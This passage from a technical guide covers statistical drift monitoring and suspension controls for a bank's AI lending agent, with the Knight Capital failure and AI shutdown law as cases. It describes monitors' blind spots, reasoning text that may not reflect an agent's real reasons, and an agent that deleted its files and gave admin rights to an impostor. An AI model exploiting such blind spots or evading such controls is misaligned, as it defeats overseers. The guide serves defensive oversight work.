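(0.5 − 0.4) × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) + (0.3 − 0.4) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) + 0 ≈ 0.051

So a change in customers that raised approvals by 4 points falls in the range that needs no action. The bank can also calculate the PSI of the decisions. A move from 60% approvals and 40% declines to 67% and 33% gives 0.021, and comparing the live agent with the reference copy on today's requests gives 0.004. Starting from 60%, the agent would have to approve about 75% of requests before the PSI of its decisions reached 0.10, and about 82% before it reached 0.25. At 75%, the bank would be lending an extra $1.5 million a day.

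The conventional thresholds fail in small samples too. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated populations that hadn't changed, the PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 borrowers in ten categories. When they simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.10, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples of 500 borrowers. The second result is a milder failure, because the convention treats 0.10 as grounds for investigation, not for rebuilding. Potgieter and colleagues suggest that a bank decide how large a shift in any category it can tolerate, then test whether the actual shift is larger.

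*The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) shows how to put error bars on the population stability index (PSI). In a sample of real loan applications, the weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries jumped in April 2020, but the error bars were very wide because lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week. A smaller rise from May onward lasted, and its error bars stayed above zero. A team that looked only at the PSI would probably have investigated the April jump instead of the later rise.

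### Distances between action distributions

Besides approving and declining applications, an agent may request documents, refer a case to a person, add a name to the collections queue or offer a loan to the broker. The bank can compare how often the live agent takes each action with how often the approved policy does.

The PSI breaks down if the agent starts doing something it never did before, because the formula then divides by a share of zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. If p and q are an action's shares under the two versions and m is their average:

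divergence = ½ × sum of p × ln(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × ln(q ÷ m)

An action with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. Dividing the result by ln 2 gives a value from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no actions in common.

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, propose this measure for banks in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They simulated agents with eight possible actions, one of them prohibited. The measure gave a median of 65 steps' warning before the prohibited action became too frequent, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only that action. The researchers had designed the drift so that the harmless actions shifted first. The result therefore shows that early warning is possible when drift begins that way, but not how often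 that happens.

The bank also needs to know how large the distance is when nothing has changed. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) used the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, to compare profiles that each covered 25 runs. Two profiles of the same agent typically differed by 0.060 to 0.069, while profiles of different agents differed by 0.149 to 0.244. A distance of 0.06 after so few runs would give the bank no reason to suspect a change.

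An agent can change which applicants it approves without changing the distribution of its decisions. If it approves weak firms and declines an equal number of sound ones, the distance remains zero. The Santander researchers acknowledge this limit, and another of their simulations shows why a bank should compare groups. They modeled 200 credit components, each of which treated applicants consistently by its own risk estimate. The gap in approval rates between people with full credit files and those with thin ones grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component ever failed its own check.

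### Comparing whole sequences

Two versions of an agent can take the same final action after very different steps. Suppose the approved policy checks a firm's payments, pulls its credit file, reads the ledger and then approves the request. If the live agent now approves the request after checking only the payments, it has dropped two safeguards without changing the decision.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measures such differences with the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other:

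sequence distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence

In the credit example, turning the four steps into two takes two deletions, so the distance is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the agent instead took all four steps but pulled the credit file before checking the payments, that would take two replacements and the distance would also be 0.5. Staff have to see which steps changed, because the same distance can mean a harmless change of order or two missing checks.

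*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also records the step at which two runs first differ and whether they gave their tools the same instructions. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) calculates the distance between action distributions, the sequence distance, the overlap in pairs of consecutive actions, and disagreement on the first action. Keeping such figures separate is sensible for a bank too, because they can move independently:

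| Measure | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Changed decisions on the same requests, even when they offset each other | Changes in how the agent reached a decision |
| Population stability index | Large shifts in who applies or in the overall mix of decisions | Offsetting changes, and modest shifts that cost a lot |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | New actions and changes in how often the agent takes each action | Who receives each action, and in what order the agent works |
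| Sequence distance | Missing, added or reordered steps | Whether a changed step matters |

### Monitoring written reasoning

In *Recursive Governance*, a simulation study from July, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) consider an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons than before. The change would not show up in its approval rate, although somebody might later exploit the new reasons. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts.

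An embedding model turns each piece of written reasoning into a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For the agents that could do the most damage, the baseline is the average of 500 such lists from validated runs. The monitor compares it with the average of the latest 100 live runs:

drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

A value of 0 means the averages point in the same direction. Even an unchanged agent will score slightly above 0, because two samples never match exactly. The bank therefore needs a threshold that allows for chance.

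Splitting the 500 validated runs into halves gives a threshold that is too low for the live monitor. This shortcut repeats the split many times, measures the distance between the halves each time, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the splits exceed. Each split compares 250 runs with 250, while the live monitor compares 500 with 100, which is noisier. The noise is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, for the halves, and to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012, for the live monitor.

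That mismatch caused the monitor to flag unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of 5%. The error is so large because the drift score sums noise across 128 dimensions, which keeps it close to its average nearly every time. The threshold is only slightly above the old average, so when the average rises by half, almost every score exceeds it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj correct this with a matched bootstrap, which uses the same sample sizes as the live monitor:

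1. Draw 500 validated runs at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
2. Separately draw 100 in the same way and average them.
3. Calculate the drift between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

With matched thresholds, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation stayed within bounds, and the seven agents with injected drift scored 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds. However, the data were synthetic, with random vectors in place of reasoning text written by a language model. The injected drift was also large, so the simulation provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect a subtle change.

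An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research in which models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers, and they treat the text only as a proxy. A sudden shift in the score is a good reason to read some of the reasoning, but a steady score doesn't show that the agent's real reasons are unchanged. A new vendor model may also write in a different style while making the same decisions, so the bank would need a new baseline.

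### The cost of looking repeatedly

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A bank that runs one such test a week runs 13 in a quarter. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹³, or 51%, so the chance of at least one is 49%. With 90 daily tests, the chance of at least one is 99%.

Testing after every new observation has a similar effect, even though successive tests share most of their data. When Li applied an ordinary test this way to scores that hadn't drifted, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. In runs with a real change, some alarms went off before the change happened, which can make a bad monitor seem to detect changes quickly.

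The bank could use a stricter level for each test, such as 0.05 ÷ 13, or about 0.4%. This controls false alarms over the quarter, but the bank has to fix the number of tests in advance and wait a week between them. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that let people check the evidence at any time and stop for any reason.

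### E-processes

An *e-process* is a running score of evidence against a hypothesis, such as "the live agent still follows the approved policy". It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

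For the credit-line agent, the bank can bet on the disagreements between the live agent and the reference copy. If both follow the same policy, each is equally likely to be the one that approves when they disagree. To bet that the live agent has become more lenient, the bank multiplies the score by 1.3 whenever the live agent approves a request that the reference copy declines, and by 0.7 whenever the live agent declines a request that the reference copy approves. If the policies are the same, the average multiplier is ½ × 1.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 1.

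If the live agent hasn't changed, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the bank can check after every request and still keep its false-alarm rate for the whole period to at most 5%. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

When the bank knows the probabilities before and after a change, the best multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new observation after the change divided by its probability before. Multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7 are best if the share of disagreements that go towards approval rises from 50% to 65%, since 0.65 ÷ 0.5 is 1.3 and 0.35 ÷ 0.5 is 0.7.

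### CUSUM

An e-process has a drawback when a change may come late. The score tends to shrink while nothing is happening, and it has to recover those losses before it can raise an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by treating any score below 1 as 1 before applying the next multiplier:

new score = multiplier × the larger of the old score and 1

The name comes from the logarithms of the multipliers, which add up instead of multiplying. The table follows both scores through six disagreements.

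| Disagreement | Live agent's decision | Multiplier | E-process | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Approves | 1.3 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| 3 | Declines | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 4 | Approves | 1.3 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 5 | Approves | 1.3 | 1.08 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Approves | 1.3 | 1.40 | 2.20 |

CUSUM repeatedly discards evidence against a change, so it will eventually give a false alarm, and a threshold of 20 would be far too low. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that with a threshold of N, the average wait for a false alarm is at least N observations. If two unchanged versions disagree 20 times a day, a threshold of 18,000 gives an average wait of at least 900 days, or ten review periods.

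### One detection and its delay

Suppose the bank releases a new version only once a month, so the live agent shouldn't change between releases. For 30 days, it disagrees with the reference copy on about 20 requests a day, approving ten that the copy declines and declining ten that the copy approves. Then an entry in its memory leads it to approve every request from a florist, which adds 8 approvals a day. The two now disagree on about 28 requests a day, and the live agent approves about 18 of them.

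Each day multiplies the score by about 1.3¹⁸ × 0.7¹⁰, or 3.2. Starting from 1, CUSUM passes 18,000 after about eight and a half days, by which time the agent has granted around $340,000 of extra credit. The weekly approval rate would have been little help, since the florists raise it by just 0.4 points, about as much as it varies by chance.

An e-process started on the day of the change would reach 20 in less than three days. One started 30 days earlier would reach it about 27 days after the change, because the month without a change would have reduced its score to almost zero. In practice, a good betting rule reduces this problem by making smaller bets when it keeps losing. E-processes suit questions with a clear starting point, such as whether last night's update changed anything, while CUSUM suits a change that could come at any time.

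This test asks whether the live agent has become more lenient at all. An agent that the bank allows to learn will fail it quickly. If the bank tolerates up to 2 extra points on the approval rate, it can bet on every request instead:

multiplier = 1 + stake × (difference − 0.02)

The difference is 1 if only the live agent approves, −1 if only the reference copy does, and 0 if they agree. With a stake of 0.14, the average multiplier is at most 1 if the true excess is 2 points or less. In the earlier example, where the excess was 3 points, the e-process would reach 20 in about two days.

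### Choosing what to bet on

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have almost no power to detect a change if its measure doesn't match the direction of that change. A bank that tests only for looser lending won't notice an agent that begins turning away good customers, so the bank should test in both directions.

It should also run them separately for each industry or region. Li found that a single test across all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate tests did. If the credit-line bank kept a CUSUM score for each of 50 industries in each direction, it would need a threshold 100 times as high to keep the same protection against false alarms. The florists' score would still reach that threshold in about a week, because nearly all the disagreements over florists are in the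 same direction.

Detection also depends on how much data the monitor gets. When a vendor's new version replaced Li's scoring model, an e-process that read one of 50 fixed items after every 20 new ones detected the change in only 7% of runs. With 200 fixed items and a reading after every five new ones, it detected the change in all runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. When the change was detected, the typical delay was around 500 items. A Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, detected the change in 8% and 40% of runs when given the same readings.

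Thresholds set on one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others, where they detected 6 and 1 of 18 drifting dialogues. A bank that changes vendors should therefore recalibrate its monitors. It can do this without examples of failure, since *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its CUSUM alarms using only runs where the agent worked properly.

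### Changes that remain hard to see

Rare actions provide too little evidence for any of these statistics. If an agent makes a serious error once in 20,000 decisions, 10,000 test cases have only a 39% chance of showing it. If the rate doubles, the chance rises to 63%, so one run without the error is only weak evidence that the rate has not risen. The bank can improve its chance of seeing the error by filling part of the test set with situations likely to provoke it, such as a request from a customer who has just gone bankrupt.

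An agent's reasons can also change without affecting its decisions until an unusual case comes up. Its written reasoning can give a clue, but the bank can check more directly by testing pairs of applications that differ in a single fact. If the agent now changes its answer when only the postcode changes, the bank knows that postcode affects its decisions, without relying on what the agent writes.

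The same approach can identify a harmful memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that neither a memory's wording nor its relevance to the case is enough to show whether it changed what the agent did. To find out, the bank would have to rerun the task without that memory, but doing this for every memory during live work takes too much computation. *DriftGuard* trains a model to predict the results of such reruns with less computation, which could help staff decide which memories to test first.

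The hardest problem is harm that develops slowly. All these measures show that decisions have changed, but not whether they have become worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes shifts that damage performance from benign ones, which shouldn't trigger a costly intervention. A lender can't easily make that distinction before the next review, because defaults take months to appear.

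The bank can at least tag every loan that the live agent granted and the reference copy would have declined. At 100 a day, there would be 9,000 such loans after 90 days, totaling $45 million. Their repayment record will show what the agent's more lenient decisions cost, but most of that evidence will arrive after the next review.

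## Setting the triggers for suspension

Loan results arrive too late to help in an emergency, so the bank has to decide on weaker evidence whether to stop its agent. It should make most of that decision in advance, because the credit-line agent makes a decision every 18 seconds and the bank loses money while staff debate how much drift to allow.

### The evidence behind each trigger

| Evidence | Example for the credit-line agent | Who or what acts |
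|---|---|---|
| Breach of a fixed limit | More than 150 approvals in an hour | Software |
| Unapproved version or tool change | The agent's instructions don't match the version record | Software |
| Measured policy change | The agent approves more requests than the reference copy | A person if the gap is moderate, software if it is large |
| Accumulated loss or complaints | Missed first payments double among loans of the same age | A person |
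| Failure of a system the agent relies on | The credit bureau stops responding | Software, for the affected requests |
| Loss of monitoring | The agent's log stops arriving | Software, after a few minutes |
| Human judgment | A loan officer sees approvals that make no sense | The person who notices |

Software should act alone when the evidence is clear and waiting for a person would be expensive. The hourly limit of 150 approvals is an example. At the approved rate, the agent makes about 120 approvals an hour, and chance alone would almost never take it to 150. If it began approving everyone, it would reach the limit in 45 minutes, after granting about $300,000 too much. A busy hour could also breach the limit, so a breach doesn't prove that the agent is at fault.

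Narayanan and Nagaraj treat version changes just as strictly. For the agents that could do the most harm, their software compares the fingerprint of the instructions with the registered one at every run, and checks every hour whether the vendor has changed the model. It suspends the agent if either has changed. A learning agent's weights change every night, so the bank would have to compare them with a list of versions that passed its release checks instead of one fixed fingerprint.

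An agent may also rely on other agents. When one agent fails its tests, Narayanan and Nagaraj block every agent that uses its output, directly or through others. In their simulation, one failure among 17 agents blocked six and left ten running. This keeps bad data from spreading, but it also stops an agent that takes only a small part of its input from the failed one. When an outside data source fails, the bank can usually hold the requests that need that source and let the rest continue.

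A broken monitor is easy to overlook because it raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor when the agent is healthy. The monitor should therefore send a signal every minute or so, and software should suspend the agent if several in a row do not arrive.

Losses make a good automatic trigger in trading, where they show up within seconds. In lending they take months to appear, and a rise in missed payments may come from a weak economy rather than the agent, so a person has to interpret it. Complaints arrive sooner, but customers rarely complain about getting too much credit.

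### What each hour of delay costs

A simple formula gives the harm an agent does before it stops:

harm before the stop = actions per hour × share that are faulty × harm per faulty action × total delay in hours

Suppose 30% of the credit-line agent's decisions are now approvals it shouldn't make. It also declines more sound firms than before, so its total approvals look normal and it stays within the hourly limit. If the bank takes four hours to stop it, the exposure is 200 × 0.3 × $5,000 × 4, or $1.2 million.

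The delay runs from the first faulty decision to the moment the agent can no longer act. The four hours might consist of 150 minutes before a monitor raises an alarm, 60 before anyone reads it, 25 to decide and 5 to cut off the agent's access. At $5,000 a minute, an instant kill switch would save only $25,000, while getting someone to read the alarm within ten minutes would save $250,000.

The bank can also use the formula in reverse. If it will accept no more than $250,000 of faulty credit, it has 50 minutes in total. A process that waits an hour for someone to read an alarm can't meet that target, so either software has to act or the bank needs staff on watch.

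When an agent drifts slowly, there is time for a person to decide whether to suspend it. The agent that began approving every florist granted an extra $40,000 a day, or $4,000 an hour. Waiting an hour for a person to review it costs little, and the reviewer may find a good reason for the change.

The formula assumes a steady rate of faulty actions, so a bank should use the highest rate the agent's permissions allow. The formula also leaves out harm from actions already under way when the agent stops.

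### How sure the bank needs to be

Stopping a healthy agent costs money too. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is faulty, *C* the cost of a needless halt and *H* the harm that a justified halt avoids, after subtracting what the halt itself costs. Suspending the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the bank regrets it only if nothing was wrong. Leaving it running has an expected cost of p × H. Suspension is worthwhile when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

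suspend if p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a needless half-day halt drives away 60 good customers worth $400 each and takes $16,000 of staff time, so C is $40,000. If the bank would avoid a net loss of $360,000 by stopping a faulty agent, the threshold is 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 360,000), or 10%. The bank should therefore stop the agent once the chance that it is faulty exceeds 10%, even if it is probably fine.

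H has to be a loss, not the amount of credit granted, since many of the borrowers will repay. Here the bank might expect to lose a third of the $1.2 million, or $400,000, and would then subtract the $40,000 cost of the halt.

The probability that an alarm reflects a real fault depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how often faults occur. Suppose the agent develops a fault on one day in 100, and the monitor catches 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days. In 10,000 days there would be 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so the chance of a fault after an alarm is about 15%, which is enough to justify a halt. If faults occurred on only one day in 200, the chance would be about 8%, and the bank should investigate before halting.

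The threshold also depends on how soon someone would examine the alarm anyway. If a risk officer will do so within ten minutes, an automatic stop prevents only ten minutes of faulty lending, or about $17,000 of losses. A half-day halt costs $40,000, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if a fault were certain. But holding new requests for ten minutes might cost $2,000. H is then about $15,000, and the threshold is about 12%. A bank with a cheap way to pause its agent can therefore act on much weaker evidence, and a cheap pause may be easier to arrange than a better monitor.

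These figures will be rough, especially for a first agent with no history of faults, but even a rough estimate can show that a rule is wrong by a factor of ten. It also gives staff a clear instruction, so a manager who knows that a 10% chance of a fault is enough to suspend the agent won't wait for proof.

### Sending moderate drift to review

Reviewing an agent is less disruptive than suspending it, so a review needs less evidence. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a two-stage rule. If an agent's drift score exceeds its threshold by up to 50%, the agent keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If the score is higher, or the person hasn't resolved the concern by a deadline, software suspends the agent until it passes its full validation again. The deadline is two days for the agents that could do the most harm, five for the middle group and 14 for the rest.

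The basic design is sound because a bank with only one threshold must choose between halting healthy agents often and catching faulty ones late. The deadline may be the most valuable part, since without it a suspect agent could keep running indefinitely if nobody answered the alert.

However, the evidence for the rule is limited. None of the 17 simulated agents scored in the range that calls for a review, so the simulation never tested the review stage, which distinguishes this rule from a single threshold.

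The multiplier of 1.5 is also the same for every agent, even though the cost of a needless halt and the harm prevented by a justified one vary widely. The deadlines have a similar problem. Two working days of the florist drift would add $80,000 of credit, while two days of the agent that gets 30% of its decisions wrong would add $6 million.

The false-alarm rates are also odd. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow 5% for the agents that could do the most harm, 1% for the middle group and 10% for the least dangerous. The cost formula implies that a bank should accept the most false alarms where a missed fault would do the most harm, so it's hard to see why the least dangerous agents have the highest rate. At the 5% rate, a bank that checks 100 agents once a day would get about five false alarms a day on average. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real data, in which one day resembles the next, could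 produce more false alarms than intended.

The credit-line bank could set both stages in money instead:

- If the agent approves 2 points more than the reference copy, which adds $200,000 of credit a day, a person reviews it.
- If it approves 5 points more, which adds $500,000 a day, software suspends it.
- If the extra credit since the start of a review reaches $400,000, software suspends it even if the review isn't finished.

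The reviewers would then have two days at a 2-point difference but only one day at 4 points. These limits assume that the bank would accept the extra lending for that long and also watches for changes in *which* firms the agent approves.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012, a fault in its order-routing software cost it over $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

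The router split customers' parent orders into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. When Knight installed new code on its eight servers in late July, a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once switched on this routine and still switched it on there.

The routine originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and didn't retest the routine. When it ran again seven years later, it kept sending orders without limit.

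Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old routine. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

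The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for certain strategies in one trading group.

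The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old routine then began running on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran, and should have disconnected it before diagnosing the fault. The attempted repair was also an untested change to a live system, which should itself trigger a suspension.

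Several of the triggers in the table would have helped Knight. Comparing the code on all eight servers could have revealed before the market opened that one had not been updated. An enforced limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A lender can similarly compare the credit its payment gateway releases with the requests customers made.

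Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. It fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the market.

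### Who may order a stop

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but had no instructions on when to disconnect the router. The law on AI leaves a similar gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. Only three of those provide a way to halt an AI system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older South Korean law on information services.

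Vietnam's law is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. That presumably rules out a request to shut down a credit agent because it is losing money or lending to people who can't repay.

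Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can stop it in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to suspend its use if there is reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights, so signs of discrimination against applicants could require suspension, but a lender's own losses would not be enough.

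Perez's main objection is that the deployer decides for itself whether it has reason to suspend. The deployer may depend on the provider for the information it needs, and it loses business by suspending. No public authority can use the stop mechanism in Article 14. An authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. At $300,000 an hour, the faulty credit agent would grant another $45 million in that time.

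Perez would give deployers access to the provider's testing records and have them report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. The authority would have to investigate when a deployer presents credible evidence, and give a reasoned decision. These changes would help with a fault that affects many banks. In an emergency, though, a bank would still have to rely on its own triggers.

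The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the two duties to 2 December 2027 for a group of systems that includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Systems already in use by then will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It's unclear whether a year of nightly learning would count as a change in design.

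A bank therefore has to settle most questions of authority in its own rules. Perez compares this with older technologies. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. At a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so trained operators handle it.

By the same reasoning, any loan officer or collections employee should be able to order a short pause in new credit increases. The officer on duty in the risk department could extend the pause or suspend the agent. That officer shouldn't need permission from the managers who run the agent, since they lose business when it stops. The managers could challenge the decision afterwards, while the suspension remains in force. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026 but not passed, would similarly let a company ask the government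 to reconsider a shutdown order within 48 hours, but require the company to obey it in the meantime.

The bank must also check that an order to stop is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop order should go to a separate program that verifies the sender and then cuts off the agent's access, so that the stop doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

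People with clear authority to act may still not use it. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station. According to Perez, riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. A written rule that names who must act, and on what evidence, makes it harder to assume that someone else will act.

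### The cost of stopping too readily

At a 10% threshold, nine out of ten borderline suspensions will be needless. The rule is still right on average, but a manager explaining the latest false alarm won't feel that it is. If the bank criticizes staff for stopping a healthy agent, they will wait longer next time, so it should judge them on the evidence they had when they acted.

False alarms also add up across monitors. Suppose the bank runs 20 automatic triggers, each of which halts a healthy agent once every 900 days on average. The bank would have a needless halt about every 45 days, or eight a year, at a total yearly cost of around $325,000. Preventing one $360,000 fault a year would cover that cost. If such faults are rarer, the bank should raise the thresholds or replace some halts with short pauses. Requiring two monitors to agree would also reduce false alarms, but the bank would have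 to wait for the slower one.

Sending every alarm to a person instead is also risky. Perez cites research showing that people lose attention when they watch a process that rarely needs them, and tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong. Knight's 97 e-mails went to a group in which nobody was responsible for answering them. Each alert should go to one named person, and software should act if that person has not responded by a set deadline. The bank should also track how often each type of alert leads to action and remove the types that almost never do.

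No bank can solve the problem of simultaneous halts alone. A small business can apply elsewhere if one lender suspends its credit agent. But if several lenders use the same model and follow Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule on version changes, a single vendor update could suspend all their most important agents within an hour. Lenders can reduce this risk by requesting dated versions of the model.

A vendor can also withdraw a model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been public for only three days, so few firms had probably come to depend on it. It returned worldwide on 1 July. The sudden loss of an established model could stop agents at many banks at once, even if each bank had set its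 triggers carefully.

In trading, simultaneous halts can make a bad market worse. Suppose many firms automatically stop buying when prices fall by 5%. With fewer buyers, prices fall further and trigger halts at firms that were still trading. Triggers tied to a firm's own behavior are less likely to cause this. A check that compares the orders leaving a router with those entering it would have caught the fault at Knight, and it wouldn't halt a healthy system just because the market was falling.

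## Choosing what to suspend and what keeps running

Once a trigger fires, the bank must decide how much to stop. Switching off the whole credit-line agent would contain most faults, but it would also stop sound lending and could leave customers' accounts half changed. A smaller suspension can often contain the fault with less disruption if the bank has prepared it in advance.

### Seven forms of suspension

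| Suspension | Fault it contains | What keeps running | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze learning | Bad updates and new memories | The current policy, with any fault it already has | The agent stops adapting |
| Return to the approved policy | A fault the agent learned since its last review | Lending on the approved terms | The bank loses useful learning too |
| Lower limits | Large losses from a fault nobody has identified | The same decisions, for less money | Sound customers get less credit |
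| Remove particular tools | Harm through one system | Work in the other systems | Tasks that need the tool pile up |
| Require human approval | Bad decisions that a person can recognize | Gathering information and recommending decisions | Staff time and slower answers |
| Stop new actions | Harm the agent has not yet begun | Unfinished actions | New requests wait |
| Stop everything | Harm from actions in progress, or an agent under an intruder's control | Nothing the agent does | Unfinished actions stay unfinished |

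The table runs roughly from least to most disruptive, but staff shouldn't work through it in order during an emergency. If an intruder controls the agent, staff should stop everything at once.

A learning freeze has to cover the agent's memory as well as its weights. The freeze keeps a fault from growing but doesn't correct it, so an agent that approves every florist will continue to do so. A lender gives up little by freezing learning, because loan results arrive slowly. The bank should also freeze learning during every other form of suspension. If staff are overruling half of the agent's recommendations, for example, the results reflect their judgment as well as the agent's.

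Lower limits give staff more time to look for the fault. The agent that wrongly approved 30% of its requests granted $300,000 of faulty credit an hour. If the bank cuts the largest increase from $5,000 to $1,000, the faulty credit falls to $60,000 an hour. A bank willing to accept $250,000 of faulty credit then has just over four hours to act instead of 50 minutes. The limit should apply to each customer's total, or the agent could still grant a customer $5,000 in five increases of $1,000. Perez describes a similar measure in the US safety regulator's recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Every car stayed on the road and received a software update that added alerts and restrictions.

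When removing tools, the bank can start with those whose effects are hardest to undo. Narayanan and Nagaraj sort tools into four classes: reading internal data, reading external data, making reversible changes, and making irreversible ones such as trades and wire transfers. They use the classes to score an agent's risk, but the bank can also use them to decide which tools to remove first. The credit-line agent would lose access to the loan-sale broker first. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra, a model in development, in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. By Perez's account, OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access and continued developing it.

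Human approval can easily become a formality. At one request every 18 seconds, a single reviewer could do little more than click. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking all 2,000 requests takes 200 hours of work a day, or 20 people for a ten-hour day. But the bank may only need to check the requests that the live agent approves and the reference copy would decline. In the earlier example, there were 100 of these a day, which one person could check in ten hours while the rest went through. This works only if the reference copy doesn't have the same fault as the live agent.

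### Why restoring the weights may not be enough

If the bank stored the approved weights, it can restore them in minutes, but the fault may not be in the weights. Suppose the agent approves every florist because of one remembered case. Even with the old weights restored, it will retrieve that case for the next florist and probably approve that florist too.

Bad training data can bring a fault back more slowly. Suppose a broken data feed recorded missed payments as paid for ten days, and the agent learned that risky firms are safe. If the bank restores the weights and then resumes learning, the agent will train on the same records and learn the same thing. If each nightly update uses the last 90 days of results, some bad records will stay in use for almost three more months.

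A fuller rollback goes like this:

1. The bank freezes learning and saves a copy of the faulty agent, including its memory, for the investigation.
2. It restores the weights, memory, instructions and tool settings from the same approved version.
3. It corrects the bad records at their source or excludes them from training.
4. It discards summaries and notes that the faulty version wrote, and restarts unfinished work from the original documents.
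5. It runs the restored agent on the stored applications and compares the results with the stored decisions.

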